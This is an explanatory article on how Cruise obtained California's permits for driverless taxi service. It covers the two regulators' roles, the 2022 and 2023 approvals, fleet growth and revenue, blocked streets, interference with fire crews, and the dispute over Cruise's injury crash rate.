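# Cruise's path to driverless taxi service and California's August 2023 approval

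## Cruise and the permits a driverless taxi needed in California

Cruise was a San Francisco company that developed self-driving cars and, for a time, sold taxi rides in them. It started in 2013, and General Motors bought it in 2016. Honda and the investment group SoftBank later took stakes, as Government Technology's *Cruise Gets Approval to Test AV Tech in San Francisco* reported. The company tested converted Chevrolet Bolts, small electric cars made by General Motors. In June 2022 Cruise received the first permit in California to charge passengers for driverless rides, limited to nighttime and part of San Francisco. On 10 August 2023 state regulators voted 3–1 to let it charge for driverless rides anywhere in the city, at any hour, with no cap on the number of cars.

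A "driverless" car here means one that runs on public roads without a safety driver, the person who sits in the vehicle, watches the automated system and can take over. California's regulators call a service that keeps a safety driver on board "drivered". Before a driverless car could carry a paying passenger, two state agencies had to approve it, each using different criteria.

### The DMV and the Commission

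The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether an automated vehicle may use public roads and approves its operational design domain, meaning the area, hours, speeds, road types and weather in which it may drive itself. Louch and Castiglione (2020) told the board of San Francisco's transportation authority in *DMV Driverless Vehicle Testing Permit for Cruise in San Francisco* that Cruise's domain for driverless testing in 2020 covered the whole city, day and night, but excluded streets with posted speeds above 30 mph and periods of heavy fog or rain.

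The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses companies that carry passengers for hire. Most of its work concerns electricity, gas, water and telephones, but its five commissioners also oversee charter carriers such as limousine firms, and they put automated taxis in the same class. The DMV oversees the car's driving, while the CPUC reviews how the company will protect its passengers. The company sets out those protections in a Passenger Safety Plan. Commissioner Genevieve Shiroma called the two agencies' roles complementary in the CPUC's *Assigned Commissioner’s Ruling Setting Status Conference/All Party Meeting to Address Safety Issues* (2023).

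A company had to get its DMV permit before applying to the CPUC. An industry group, the Self-Driving Coalition for Safer Streets, asked the CPUC to let companies apply to both agencies at once to save time. The CPUC refused in its *Decision Authorizing Deployment of Drivered and Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (2020), known as the Deployment Decision, because it relied on the DMV permit as evidence that the vehicle was safe. If the DMV suspends a company's permit, the company automatically loses its authority to carry passengers until the DMV restores the permit.

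California DMV (2021) listed the main conditions for a commercial-use permit. The manufacturer must define the operational design domain, verify that the technology can detect and respond to road situations in line with the Vehicle Code, give police and fire crews a plan for dealing with the cars, and show $5 million in insurance or a bond. It must also certify that it has tested the vehicles and is satisfied that they are safe for public roads. That last condition depends on the manufacturer's own judgement. None of the listed conditions sets a crash rate that the cars must beat.

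The division of responsibility between the DMV and the Commission is especially awkward for unplanned stops, in which a driverless car halts in a traffic lane or another unsuitable place and stays there until the company moves it remotely or sends someone to collect it. The DMV oversees the driving failure and the Commission oversees the treatment of the passenger stuck in the car, but the cities feared that no agency in particular was responsible for the effect on others, such as a bus stuck behind the car.

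In 2020 the transport agencies of San Francisco and Los Angeles asked the Commission to let companies collect fares only where the local government had explicitly agreed. The companies replied that this would create a patchwork of conflicting rules, and the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving sided with them. The Commission did too, objecting that the proposal would give each city a veto. Cities remained responsible for enforcing traffic law, but in 2022 San Francisco, Sacramento, Oakland and Los Angeles argued that police could not cite a driverless car for a moving violation, and asked the Commission to hold back any expansion until this was fixed. In its *Resolution Approving Cruise LLC’s Application for Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Passenger* (2022), the Commission called this a "perceived" gap and noted that the Vehicle Code was the DMV's responsibility.

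### Three DMV permits and four CPUC programmes

The basic DMV permit lets a manufacturer test with a safety driver in the car. By November 2020, 59 companies held one. Testing without a safety driver requires a second permit, which the DMV introduced in 2018. An applicant must already have tested its cars under controlled conditions that resemble those in the planned area. It must also notify local governments, monitor the cars continuously, keep a two-way link between the car's occupants and a remote operator, and report collisions within ten days. Five companies had this permit when Louch and Castiglione wrote, and only Cruise had it for San Francisco.

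A deployment permit lets a company move its vehicles beyond testing and sell its service. On 30 September 2021, the DMV issued one to Cruise and another to Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. It had then approved three in total.

The Commission issues pilot and deployment permits. A company with a pilot permit must offer rides for free and may not put strangers together in one car, while a company with a deployment permit may charge fares and offer shared rides. Each type of permit has one programme with a safety driver and one without, for four in total. According to CPUC (2022), the drivered pilot requires the DMV's ordinary testing permit, the driverless pilot requires its driverless testing permit, and both deployment programmes require its deployment permit.

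The two pilots date from 2018. The CPUC required at that point that a company's cars run for at least 30 days under the matching DMV permit before they took passengers. It banned fares because it wanted riders to notice that they were taking part in a trial and to report what they saw. Cruise eventually obtained all seven permissions:

| Date | Agency | Permit | What it let Cruise do | DMV permit it presupposed |
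|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | DMV | Testing | Test on public roads with a safety driver | None |
| 19 February 2020 | CPUC | Drivered pilot | Carry the public free, with a safety driver | Testing |
| 15 October 2020 | DMV | Driverless testing | Test in San Francisco without a safety driver | None |
| June 2021 | CPUC | Driverless pilot | Carry the public free, without a safety driver | Driverless testing |
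| 30 September 2021 | DMV | Deployment | Use its cars commercially in parts of San Francisco | None |
| 28 February 2022 | CPUC | Drivered deployment | Charge for rides with a safety driver | Deployment |
| 2 June 2022 | CPUC | Driverless deployment | Charge for rides without a safety driver | Deployment |

The June 2021 date is partly an inference. The driverless pilot permit came with a twelve-month exemption from one of the carrier rules. The CPUC recorded that Cruise had renewed the exemption once and that it would end on 2 June 2023, so the first term would have begun in early June 2021.

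A new permit did not cancel the lower-level permits Cruise already held. By the summer of 2023, Cruise could already run driverless cars all over San Francisco at any hour and carry passengers in them for free. The limits on area and hours in its deployment permit applied to the rides it charged for, according to the background to the CPUC's *Resolution Approving Authorization for Cruise LLC’s Expanded Service* (2023).

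### The Deployment Decision and San Francisco's challenge

The commissioners made fares possible by adopting the Deployment Decision on 19 November 2020. They noted that seven companies with different vehicles and business models had driven more than 600,000 miles in the pilots, and reasoned that a paid service was the next step because free rides could provide only limited information about a real business.

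The evidence was weaker than that total suggests. By its own account, the CPUC had issued no permit for the driverless pilot when it adopted the decision, so all of those miles came from cars with a safety driver. The Commission still opened the way to fares in cars without one. For comparison, Louch and Castiglione wrote that before the pandemic, services such as Uber and Lyft covered more than 600,000 miles on San Francisco's streets in a single Saturday. They also noted that the draft put no limit on how many vehicles a permit holder could deploy.

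The decision set four goals for the programmes:

- protect passenger safety
- extend the benefits of the technology to all Californians, including people with disabilities
- improve transport options for all, particularly in disadvantaged and low-income communities
- cut greenhouse gases and air pollution, particularly in disadvantaged communities

The Commission set no performance targets. The companies had argued that nobody could set a sensible target for a service that did not yet exist at any scale, and that a bad one might end the service. San Francisco, Los Angeles, the American Automobile Association's California clubs and the Sierra Club agreed that uniform performance standards were premature. But they wanted the Commission to set more detailed goals at the outset and allow only companies that could meet them to offer commercial service. The Sierra Club worried that companies would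 defend loose rules once they had got used to them. The Commission chose instead to collect data through quarterly reports, including where each trip began and ended, and to reconsider targets when the industry was more mature.

The CPUC's decision set an equity goal but no target, which gave objectors very little basis for a challenge. When San Francisco objected in 2021 that Cruise's proposed service area left out the neighbourhoods the city had marked as equity priorities, the CPUC answered that its decision did not require any company to serve a particular area.

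San Francisco had also proposed a fifth goal, "Street Safety", under which automated passenger service should improve safety for all road users. An expert committee would have judged whether each applicant's cars drove more safely than a typical human. The city argued that no federal standard for automated driving existed, so only the DMV and the Commission could create one. The companies said that this would duplicate the DMV's work and confuse the two agencies' jurisdictions, and the Commission agreed. Two agencies assessing the same software could well have reached conflicting conclusions, but because the Commission rejected the goal, neither agency had to make the comparison with human drivers that the city wanted.

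On 23 December 2020, the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority asked the Commission to rehear the case. They relied on the California Environmental Quality Act, which requires public agencies to study the environmental effects of projects before approving them. They argued that fleets of automated taxis could add to congestion, delay public transport and increase emissions, so the Commission should have prepared an environmental impact report before making its decision. As a fallback, they suggested that the Commission recast the decision as a first, information-gathering phase and leave the full environmental review to later phases.

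The CPUC's *Order Modifying Certain Holdings of Decision 20-11-046 and Denying Rehearing* (2021) denied the main request on 6 May 2021. The Commission held that rules by themselves put no cars on the road, and that any effect of the services that might follow was too speculative to study. This reading seems narrow, because the whole purpose of the original decision was to let companies run paid services, although nobody could have said in early 2021 how many cars would result.

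San Francisco had more success with its fallback request. The Commission renamed the deployment programmes "Phase I" and committed to starting a Phase II, in which it would evaluate the data, within three years of the first deployment permit. It had earlier declined to set goals for congestion, kerb use and public transport, and it now said that in Phase II it would consider the data it was collecting on those subjects. Parties could also raise the environmental law again then. San Francisco thus won a deadline and another chance to argue its case, but no fleet cap or performance standard, and the order did not delay the permits Cruise was about to seek. The Commission issued the first deployment permits in February 2022, so Phase II was due to start by February 2025. The CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), part of a separate rulemaking on automated passenger service, was still a proposal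 in September 2026.

### How the Commission judged an application

A company applies for paid driverless service by advice letter, a simplified written application that the Commission decides without an evidentiary hearing. The letter's tier determines who decides. A first application requires a Tier 3 letter. The staff of the Consumer Protection and Enforcement Division review it and draft a resolution, the public can comment, and the commissioners vote. Later changes that would "materially affect" the company's safety arrangements require a Tier 2 letter, which the staff can normally approve.

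Companies objected to the Tier 3 procedure, predicting that it would take more than ten months and become political. They asked for staff to issue the permits and publish each safety plan afterwards. The CPUC kept the commissioners' vote, reasoning that other parties had a right to notice and a chance to respond. Cruise applied on 5 November 2021, five weeks after it received its DMV deployment permit, and the commissioners approved the application just under seven months later. Adding fares to a service with a safety driver was much simpler, because a pilot participant in good standing only had to show staff its DMV deployment permit and accept the new reporting conditions.

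Most of the argument over a driverless application concerns the Passenger Safety Plan. It has to explain how the company will:

- minimise the risks to passengers who ride without a driver
- prevent and respond to assault and harassment in shared rides, if it means to offer them (Cruise did not)
- respond to unsafe situations inside or outside the car, such as a hostile person
- teach passengers about the technology and the safety procedures
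- make sure that customers can identify the right car and get in and out safely
- let passengers reach the company during the ride and get a timely, complete answer
- collect, answer and keep comments and complaints
- make all of these measures work for passengers with disabilities

The staff then check whether the application contains everything the Deployment Decision asks for and whether the plan covers every item on the list. They also assess whether the plan's measures would reasonably protect passengers in the particular service the company proposes. When the CPUC approved Cruise's first paid service, it said that a plan that is reasonable for quiet streets at night might not be reasonable for downtown at rush hour.

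Neither test depends on how well the cars have driven so far. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance wanted the Commission to reject Cruise's application until the Commission had more driverless data and had looked into reported incidents. The Commission replied that the Deployment Decision made no permit conditional on mileage or any similar threshold. In the same resolution, its staff conceded that they could not describe the net effect of automated vehicles on safety with the data they had. The tests did not require the Commission to settle that question before it approved Cruise's application.

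Anyone may protest an advice letter within 20 days, but a protest may not reopen something the CPUC has already decided. Disability Rights California, a legal advocacy group, argued in a 2021 protest that federal disability law obliged Cruise to provide wheelchair-accessible cars or an equivalent service. The CPUC ruled that this was not a proper ground for protest because the Deployment Decision had required no specific accessibility measures. It only encouraged Cruise to take the comments into account.

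The parties disagreed about what counted as a material change. The Commission specified in 2022 that Cruise would need an approved Tier 2 letter before it extended its hours, area, road types, speeds or weather conditions. Cruise complained that this was a new requirement, but the Commission called it a clarification of the old one and kept it. Four cities, including San Francisco, wanted the same rule to apply if Cruise put more than the proposed 30 cars on the road. The Commission accepted that scale could affect safety, but left Cruise to discuss with Commission staff whether a larger fleet required a letter. When Cruise filed a Tier 2 letter in December 2022, the staff decided it raised policy questions too large for them to settle and sent it to the commissioners, who voted on the expansion in public.

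## From test drives to paid rides, and on to other cities

Cruise carried its own employees for about five years before it opened its driverless cars to the public. Around the end of 2016, staff began using an app to call a self-driving Bolt from home to the San Francisco office, as Korosec (2017) reported in *Cruise Automation Is Testing an App For Hailing Self-Driving Cars*. By August 2017 Cruise had a wider staff service, Cruise Anywhere, which ran 16 to 24 hours a day, every day, and which employees could use for any trip, according to SiliconANGLE's *GM-owned Cruise hits the streets of San Francisco with self-driving taxi test* (2017). Every ride had a safety driver at the wheel. Colias, in *GM's Self-Driving Unit Launches Ride-Hailing App*, put the number of employees at about 150 and saw the service as a sign that General Motors might build its own taxi network and bypass its partner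 Lyft.

### The first rides without a driver

Cruise missed its goal of running a driverless ride-hailing service by the end of 2019. On 9 December 2020, it announced that it was sending out cars with nobody behind the wheel, Transport Topics reported in *GM's Cruise to Deploy Driverless Cars in San Francisco*. Staff watched the cars remotely, and Dan Ammann, then Cruise's chief executive, would not say when a public service might follow.

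These tests were modest. The DMV permit covered only five cars, and Cruise's video of the first trip showed the car in a residential area at night, with no other moving traffic. The cars had no driver, but an operator sat in the passenger seat who had a "kill switch" but no access to the driving controls, according to Axios' *Cruise unleashes driverless test cars in San Francisco* (2020).

That came eleven months later, on 1 November 2021. Cruise sent out a car with nobody inside at about 11 p.m., and twenty minutes later Kyle Vogt, co-founder and then president, hailed it with the app. The car, named Sourdough, took him to a music venue. In posts quoted by The Robot Report, Vogt wrote that Cruise had until then always tested with a person in the driver's or passenger's seat. Cruise already had permission to give the public free rides, but it limited the service to employees for three more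 months.

Cruise applied for permission to charge for driverless rides four days after Vogt's trip. The Commission required an applicant to attest that a representative car had operated on California roads for at least 30 days since the company received its DMV deployment permit. In its reply to objectors that December, Cruise (2021) described this as 30 days of driverless operations. If Vogt's account is right, an employee was probably in the passenger seat for nearly all of those days.

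On 1 February 2022 Cruise invited the public to sign up for free driverless rides. SoftBank had promised the company another $1.35 billion once it began operating fully driverless cars, and Vogt announced in Cruise's *Welcome, Riders* (2022) that it had reached that milestone. Hetzner (2022) noted in *Fancy a spin in a robotaxi?* that only a handful of cars were available, but General Motors' chief executive, Mary Barra, told shareholders that the launch brought Cruise closer to $50 billion in annual revenue by the end of the decade.

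Cruise carried its first paying passengers on the night of 22 June 2022, according to *Cruise hits milestone by charging for robotaxis rides in SF* (Wessling, 2022). It charged a base fee of $5, plus 90 cents a mile and 40 cents a minute. In a comparison by Electrek (2022), a 1.3-mile trip cost $8.72 with Cruise, including taxes, and $10.41 with Uber. Cruise was about 16% cheaper, a small saving for a service with no drivers to pay.

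In *We're going commercial* (2022), Cruise called itself the first and only company to run a commercial driverless service in a major US city. That claim depends heavily on the word "major", because Waymo had been running a driverless ride-hailing service in the Phoenix area since October 2020, although in easier, suburban conditions.

### What Resolution TL-19137 allowed

The commissioners approved the paid service on 2 June 2022. All four who took part voted in favour, and the fifth, John Reynolds, recused himself. CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022) and the CPUC announcement that day described the service as follows:

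- up to 30 electric cars
- selected surface streets, outside the dense downtown core
- 10 p.m. to 6 a.m.
- a maximum speed of 30 mph
- no driving in heavy rain, fog or smoke, or in hail, sleet or snow
- no driving in light-rail lanes or over heavy-rail crossings, and no crossing of tram or cable-car routes unless a sign or signal controls the junction
- no shared rides between strangers

Cruise had proposed this service, in line with what the DMV had approved. The Commission added a requirement that Cruise submit a new application before relaxing the operating limits, but Cruise could add cars without one. San Francisco (2022) warned that the Commission was about to allow an unlimited number of driverless cars with no further vote. The city also complained that nobody could tell where the cars were allowed to go. Cruise's application contained one map covering about 20% of the city's roads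 and another covering all of them, and Vogt had tweeted a third map that differed from both.

The Commission had very little driving to judge by. Automated cars had covered fewer than 2 million miles in its pilot programmes, and Cruise had driven less than 1% of that, or under 20,000 miles. The Commission relied instead on the mild conditions of quiet streets, low speeds and little traffic. That was a reasonable basis for a small night service, but it gave the Commission almost no basis for judging Cruise's later request to operate downtown in the daytime. To learn more, the Commission ordered Cruise to report at a future workshop on how its safety measures had worked in practice.

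The Commission received 29 comments on the draft resolution. Of these, 23 supported Cruise, including letters from state legislators, chambers of commerce and groups representing blind people.

### Double parking, neighbourhoods and wheelchairs

San Francisco's main complaint was that Cruise's cars stopped in the traffic lane to let passengers in and out. In November 2021 the city pointed to two of Cruise's promotional videos and argued that such stops were illegal and put passengers' convenience ahead of everyone else's safety. Cruise replied that California law lets commercial vehicles stop more than 18 inches from the kerb when "reasonably necessary" for loading, and that its taxis were commercial vehicles. It wrote that the cars looked for kerb space first and double-parked only if they found none. None of the 14 stops in the videos was somewhere the city had restricted double parking.

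One of those stops shows how hard it was to settle the matter from video. The passenger stood beside a marked loading zone, but the car stopped across the street. The city took this as a sign that the software ignored legal kerb space. Cruise said the requested address was on the car's side, where the kerb was full, and the passenger had crossed the road to get a better shot of the car arriving.

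In May 2022 the city reported on a larger sample. Its staff had reviewed 75 videos showing at least 85 stops and found none at the kerb, even where there was room. The videos were not a random sample of rides, but Cruise and its employees had posted many of them and are unlikely to have picked clips that made the cars look bad. If the cars really tried the kerb first, they should have managed it at least once. The city concluded that the cars could not recognise a legal loading space and pull into it. It noted that human drivers in San Francisco had received more than 80,000 citations in recent years for similar stops.

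The Commission did not rule on whether the stops were legal. It agreed that they were riskier, since passengers had to walk through the roadway with less protection from traffic, but it could not say how much riskier. Near misses do not appear in collision records, and counting them takes hours of video analysis or people watching the street. The Commission decided that the night-time limits kept the risk low enough and asked its staff to discuss collecting data on pick-ups and drop-offs. Liedtke (2022), in *GM's Cruise can now charge for robotaxi rides in San Francisco*, described the cars as unable to stop at the kerb and noted that the regulators had approved them anyway.

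In its reply about the neighbourhoods left out of its first service area, Cruise made a legal point that the Commission accepted. It also wrote that it planned to cover all of San Francisco eventually, and that its vehicles had delivered more than 1.8 million meals since the start of the pandemic, about 80% of them in poor areas. The deliveries helped people but did not provide rides in the neighbourhoods left out. Cruise also said it had pledged at least 1% of its fleet to community work.

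Disability Rights California wanted wheelchair-accessible cars, aids for deaf and deafblind passengers, disability training for staff and a separate category for complaints about access. Cruise cited recent federal court rulings that private transport companies need not buy accessible vehicles with fewer than eight seats. It wrote that a folding wheelchair would fit in its cars and that it was testing a version of its planned Origin shuttle with a ramp. The Commission rejected the protest, so wheelchair users who could not transfer to a car seat had to wait for the Origin, which General Motors postponed indefinitely in 2024.

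### A fast-growing fleet and very little revenue

When Cruise collected its first fares, Vogt hoped to have "hundreds" of cars covering all of San Francisco by the end of 2022. Growth was slower at first. CBT News' *GM's robotaxi service Cruise plans expansion to Phoenix and Austin* reported about 70 driverless cars in September 2022, while other accounts said 100. By March 2023 Cruise had roughly 160, up from two a year earlier, according to Fortune (2023).

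The number of driverless cars then more than doubled in four months. On 25 July 2023 Vogt told General Motors' investors that Cruise had recently had 390 running at once and that they would see "several times this scale" within six months. According to the transcript in MarketBeat's *General Motors Q2 2023 Earnings Results & Report* (2023), he also reported more than 10,000 rides a week, after average growth of 49% a month for half a year. That rate implies only about 900 rides a week in January. San Francisco had repeatedly asked how many cars were on its streets. Cruise first answered on 7 August, according to San Francisco (2023), two weeks after Vogt gave investors the company-wide figure.

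Cruise's rides grew much faster than its income from them. In November 2022 it started daytime driverless rides in San Francisco, beginning with employees, according to Tesla North's *Cruise Launches Daytime Driverless Rides in San Francisco* (2022). By July 2023 much of its San Francisco fleet was running throughout the city at all hours, but every daytime ride there added to its costs and earned nothing. Cruise had asked the Commission in December 2022 to lift the limits on paid rides.

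General Motors needed Cruise to earn money. The target was $1 billion in revenue by 2025, but Cruise lost $561 million in the first three months of 2023, and most of its $30 million in revenue came from interest and other sources outside its main business. The year-on-year comparison in ABC News' *With US vehicle prices averaging near $50K* implies that General Motors spent about $600 million on Cruise in the following quarter.

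If each of the 10,000 weekly rides had earned the sample fare of $8.72, Cruise would have taken in roughly $4.5 million a year, less than General Motors was spending on it each day. To earn $1 billion a year at that fare, Cruise would have needed about 2.2 million rides a week.

Daytime fares in one city could not have closed that gap, but the plan needed them, along with many more cars and cheaper ones. Vogt told investors that the cost per mile had been falling by 15% a month and would drop below $1 as Cruise moved to new hardware. Much of the saving was to come from the Origin, a six-seat shuttle with no steering wheel or pedals, built to last far longer than a converted Bolt. General Motors needed a federal exemption to put the Origin into service and still did not have one in September 2023.

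### Phoenix, Austin and three more cities

Vogt announced Cruise's first expansion beyond California on 12 September 2022. He told an investor conference that driverless rides would begin in Phoenix and Austin within 90 days but gave few details of the service (Claims Journal, 2022).

Arizona and Texas required much less of driverless taxi companies than California did. A 2021 Arizona law required a company to certify in writing that its cars could obey traffic law and stop safely if the system failed, and to file a plan for dealing with the police. Texas Senate Bill 2205 of 2017 let a car operate with nobody inside if it could obey traffic law, carried a recording device, met federal standards, and was registered and insured. Neither state had commissioners vote publicly on each company's paid driverless service, as California did. Texas also barred its cities from making their own rules,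 so Austin had even less influence than San Francisco, whose officials could at least protest to the Commission.

Texas has since moved closer to California's approach. Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, requires companies to get authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles before running driverless vehicles commercially. By then General Motors had stopped funding Cruise's taxi business.

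Cruise was operating in Phoenix and Austin by the summer of 2023. Vogt told investors in July that the company had extended its service area and hours in both cities and would expand them "significantly" within 30 days. He also promised commercial service in two or three more cities within 12 weeks, for a total of up to six. He could reach six only by counting Phoenix and Austin as existing commercial markets alongside San Francisco.

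The 12 weeks ended in mid-October. Later that month California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and within days the company grounded its driverless cars everywhere, as Fortune (2023) reported. The halt covered Houston, Dallas and Miami as well as Phoenix and Austin. Cruise had therefore reached all five cities, but it was not necessarily selling driverless rides to the public in each. Any paid service that opened in the last three cities on Vogt's schedule could have run for at most about three months before the halt.

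When Cruise returned to the road in 2024, it mostly did testing. It resumed driving in Phoenix in May, and later in Dallas and Houston, with test drivers at the wheel, according to Transport Topics' *GM's Cruise Targets Resumption of Driverless Rides This Year*. By October it had restarted limited driverless testing in Houston. Fortune (2024) reported that General Motors had set no date for paid rides, and that Cruise had lost another $435 million in the three months to September.

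## The evidence on blocked streets, emergency crews and crashes

Cruise designed its cars to stop when the software could not find a safe way to proceed. The DMV requires this fallback, which the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Stopping may well be safest for the people in the car, but the stopped car can block a traffic lane, a tram line or a fire station's driveway.

### What happens in an unplanned stop

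Once a car has stopped, a remote adviser tries to get it moving again. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Reporters' Transcript* (2023) of a conference on 7 August 2023, Cruise's advisers could see the car's position, live video and the objects its sensors had detected. They could confirm the right path or accept one the software proposed, but could not steer or brake. Waymo's advisers worked in much the same way. David Margines, one of Waymo's product directors, explained that a command to brake might reach the car too late because of the connection delay. If the advice fails, the company sends a crew to restart the car or drive it away.

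On the night of Tuesday 28 June 2022, six days after Cruise's first paid rides, more than a dozen of its driverless cars stopped on Gough Street and blocked every lane, according to *Over A Dozen Cruise Driverless Taxis Blocked Traffic In San Francisco* (Nedelea, 2022). Other accounts gave lower numbers; SFist's *GM Cruise Robotaxis Blocked SF Streets More Frequently Than We Knew* (2022) reported at least eight cars.

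The first Cruise employee arrived in about 20 minutes and put out warning triangles, according to a Reddit post cited in The Drive's *A Swarm of Self-Driving Cruise Taxis Blocked San Francisco Traffic for Hours*. Five or six more followed and eventually moved the cars by hand. Despite the quick response, the street was impassable for a couple of hours, according to Engadget's *A swarm of Cruise robotaxis blocked San Francisco traffic for hours*.

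Cruise apologised and said that an issue had caused the cars to "cluster together". *When Self-Driving Cars Won't Drive*, a summary of reporting by WIRED, says that nearly 60 cars had lost contact with Cruise's servers for 90 minutes, and that Cruise had had at least four such outages since May. Without a connection, the remote advisers could not help the cars. Crews can collect a single stalled car fairly quickly, but collecting 60 at once takes longer.

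San Francisco's trams share much of their route with other traffic and cannot steer around a stopped car. The city told the Commission that a single 15-minute blockage could disrupt the timetable for hours and affect tens of thousands of riders.

Fire crews have little time to spare because a fire can double in size in a minute. When a driverless car blocks a narrow street, the engine has to reverse or go around the block. When a car blocks a station driveway, dispatchers have to send a crew from farther away. A moving car can also be dangerous at a fire. If it drives over an empty hose, it can drag the hose and sweep firefighters off their feet. If the hose is full, it can burst and cut off the water.

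In several incidents in early 2023, cars should have stopped sooner. On 23 January a driverless Cruise car drove into a fire scene, and a firefighter banged on its hood and smashed a window to make it stop. On 21 March two more drove through tape closing a road after a storm, and one got caught in fallen power lines. San Francisco (2023) described both cases in its comments to the Commission that May.

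### What the city could count

The companies did not have to track unplanned stops or report them to the Commission. The city relied on people who happened to call 911 or file a report. Before the vote, the city produced three main totals, all of which include Waymo's cars as well as Cruise's.

| What the city counted | Period | Who reported it | Cruise's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 unplanned stops | 29 May to 31 December 2022 | 911 callers | The "large majority" |
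| Almost 600 street incidents, including stops, erratic driving and illegal moves | June 2022 to June 2023 | The public and city workers | No figure for the whole period |
| 55 cases of interference with fire crews | 2023, up to 7 August | Fire Department staff, in writing | Most of the first 18 |

The count of 92 comes from *Protest of Cruise LLC Tier 2 Advice Letter (0002)* (2023), in which the city's transport agency, SFMTA, and its partners opposed the expansion. The total of almost 600 comes from *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), the City and County of San Francisco's slides for the August conference. The slides listed about 50 Fire Department reports, but the fire chief raised the number to 55 when she spoke because five more had come in over the weekend.

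These totals are probably too low, since most people who get stuck behind a car do not report it. They also rose quickly, from 101 incidents that San Francisco attributed to Cruise in the last seven months of 2022 to 154 in the first four months of 2023.

Cruise's reported incidents rose about as fast as its driverless mileage, so the increase does not show that its cars were getting worse. Incidents averaged about 12 a month from June to November 2022 and 58 a month in March and April 2023, nearly five times as many. Driverless mileage grew from roughly 62,000 miles a month under Cruise's DMV test permit in the first of those periods to about 320,000 a month between January and mid-July 2023. The comparison is rough because the periods do not match exactly. For a bus driver, though, the number of blocked streets matters more than the rate per mile, and Cruise was planning a fleet several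 times larger.

The timing of the incidents also worried the city. About 81% of the Cruise incidents with a recorded time happened between 7 p.m. and 7 a.m., and only 12% during the morning and evening rush hours. The city could not tell whether the cars had trouble in the dark or drove more at night. Cruise later said it ran roughly 300 cars in San Francisco at night and 100 by day, which could explain much of the pattern. If so, expanding daytime service would cause more incidents at the hours when they delayed the most people.

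The Commission agreed that the stops were hazardous, but called the city's reports "anecdotes" and said they were not robust enough to change its findings. That description is fair, because the reports depended on who chose to call them in. Still, the Commission had not required the companies to collect better data. It proposed new reporting rules in May 2023, and they were still under discussion when it voted.

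### The conference of 7 August 2023

Three days before the vote, Commissioner Shiroma brought the companies and the city's emergency services together to discuss the stops. Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson told the commissioners that she was "not anti-technology" and accepted that automated cars could prevent drunk driving and speeding. But she said the cars were not ready because of their effect on her crews. For years, she said, the companies had told firefighters how to handle the cars without asking how fire crews worked.

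Nicholson objected especially to the time her staff spent on stranded cars. Firefighters can get a human driver to move with a gesture or a shout, but they had to phone the company or talk to a remote adviser through the car window to move a driverless car. Most firefighters do not carry phones on emergency calls. Cruise and Waymo also offered to let emergency workers drive the cars away themselves. Nicholson replied that it was "not our job to babysit their vehicles" and that crews had sometimes spent 30 minutes doing so.

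Cruise presented much smaller numbers. Prashanthi Raman, its head of government affairs, said Cruise had recorded 177 unexpected "vehicle retrieval events" between 1 January and 18 July 2023, in which a car got stuck and field staff had to attend. Passengers were on board in 26 of them. That was about one retrieval for every 11,500 driverless miles, and Raman said the rate had improved to one in 30,000 by June.

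She gave four causes:

- faults in equipment such as doors, windows and tablets (54%)
- interference by the public, such as slashed tyres (22%)
- remote staff ordering a stop too cautiously (17%)
- lost connections (7%)

Remote staff, whose job was to get cars moving, had therefore caused about 30 of the 177 retrievals themselves.

Raman said that Cruise resolved these events in 14 minutes on average. San Francisco later pointed out that Cruise had not explained whether it measured that time from when the car stopped or from when staff decided to send a crew. An average also hides the long delays, which matter most to fire crews and tram passengers. Waymo reported 58 similar stops with riders on board in the first half of 2023 and an average of about 10 minutes.

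The counts differed most on incidents involving emergency services. Cruise searched its 177 records for keywords and found only two retrievals that involved San Francisco's emergency crews, who could get around the car both times. The Fire Department had 55 reports of interference, some of which involved Waymo. Commissioner Darcie Houck asked the companies to reconcile the numbers. Raman answered that "unexpected stop" had no agreed definition and that Cruise had not had time to check every record by hand.

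Most of the disagreement probably comes from what each side counted. Julia Friedlander of the city's transport agency said the city had recently had a handful of troubling incidents with the companies, none of them classed as retrievals. A car that blocks a fire engine for three minutes and then drives off with remote help would appear in the Fire Department's reports but not among Cruise's 177 retrievals.

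Cruise counted 168,000 encounters with emergency scenes over the same period and said that its software handled 98 to 99% of them alone. In the remaining 1 to 2%, or about 8 to 17 encounters a day, the car needed human advice. Cruise did not say how many of those encounters delayed anyone.

Accounts conflicted even about a single, widely filmed incident. On 9 June 2023 a driverless Cruise car stopped near the scene of a mass shooting in the Mission District. In a bystander's video, a police officer said it was blocking medical and fire crews. Cruise said the car had stopped, made a U-turn and pulled over, and that emergency vehicles could pass throughout. The police department later said the car had not delayed its response. In the California Public Utilities Commission's *Assigned Commissioner's Ruling Setting Status Conference/All Party Meeting* (2023), Shiroma cited the possible conflict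 over this incident as a reason to hear from people with first-hand knowledge.

### Four injury crashes and a disputed rate

The argument about crashes began when the Commission's draft approval described Cruise's safety record as good. San Francisco responded by calculating Cruise's injury crash rate. It found four injury crashes between June and November 2022 while Cruise's cars were in autonomous mode, and estimated that Cruise had driven 789,976 miles in California in that time, a rate of 506 injury crashes per 100 million miles. The city compared this with the 2021 national average for human drivers, 80 injuries per 100 million miles, and concluded that Cruise's rate was 6.3 times as high.

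The city made two choices that favoured Cruise. It counted each Cruise crash once, however many people were hurt, but the figure it used for human drivers counts every injured person. It also added together the miles reported to the DMV and the Commission, which may have counted some miles twice.

With only four crashes, chance could have changed the result a great deal. Under the assumptions of a Poisson model, that crashes happen independently and at a steady underlying rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 138 to 1,296 per 100 million miles. Even the lower end of that wide range is above 80, so the small sample alone does not explain the difference.

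The California Public Utilities Commission raised other objections in *Resolution TL-19145* (2023). Three of the four cars had a safety driver on board. In three of the crashes, another road user struck the rear of the Cruise car, and in one of those the safety driver had already taken over. The Commission also objected that the city had compared driving in San Francisco with a national average without adjusting for road type or how built-up the area was.

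Cruise's own crash descriptions support much of this criticism. In August a Honda hit the back of a Cruise car that was waiting at a red light, then reversed and hit it again. In September a motorcyclist changed lanes behind a Cruise car and touched its bumper. In one of the two June crashes, a safety driver swerved around a car backing out of a parking space, and a cyclist hit the rear of the Cruise car. The cyclist did not report an injury until the next day.

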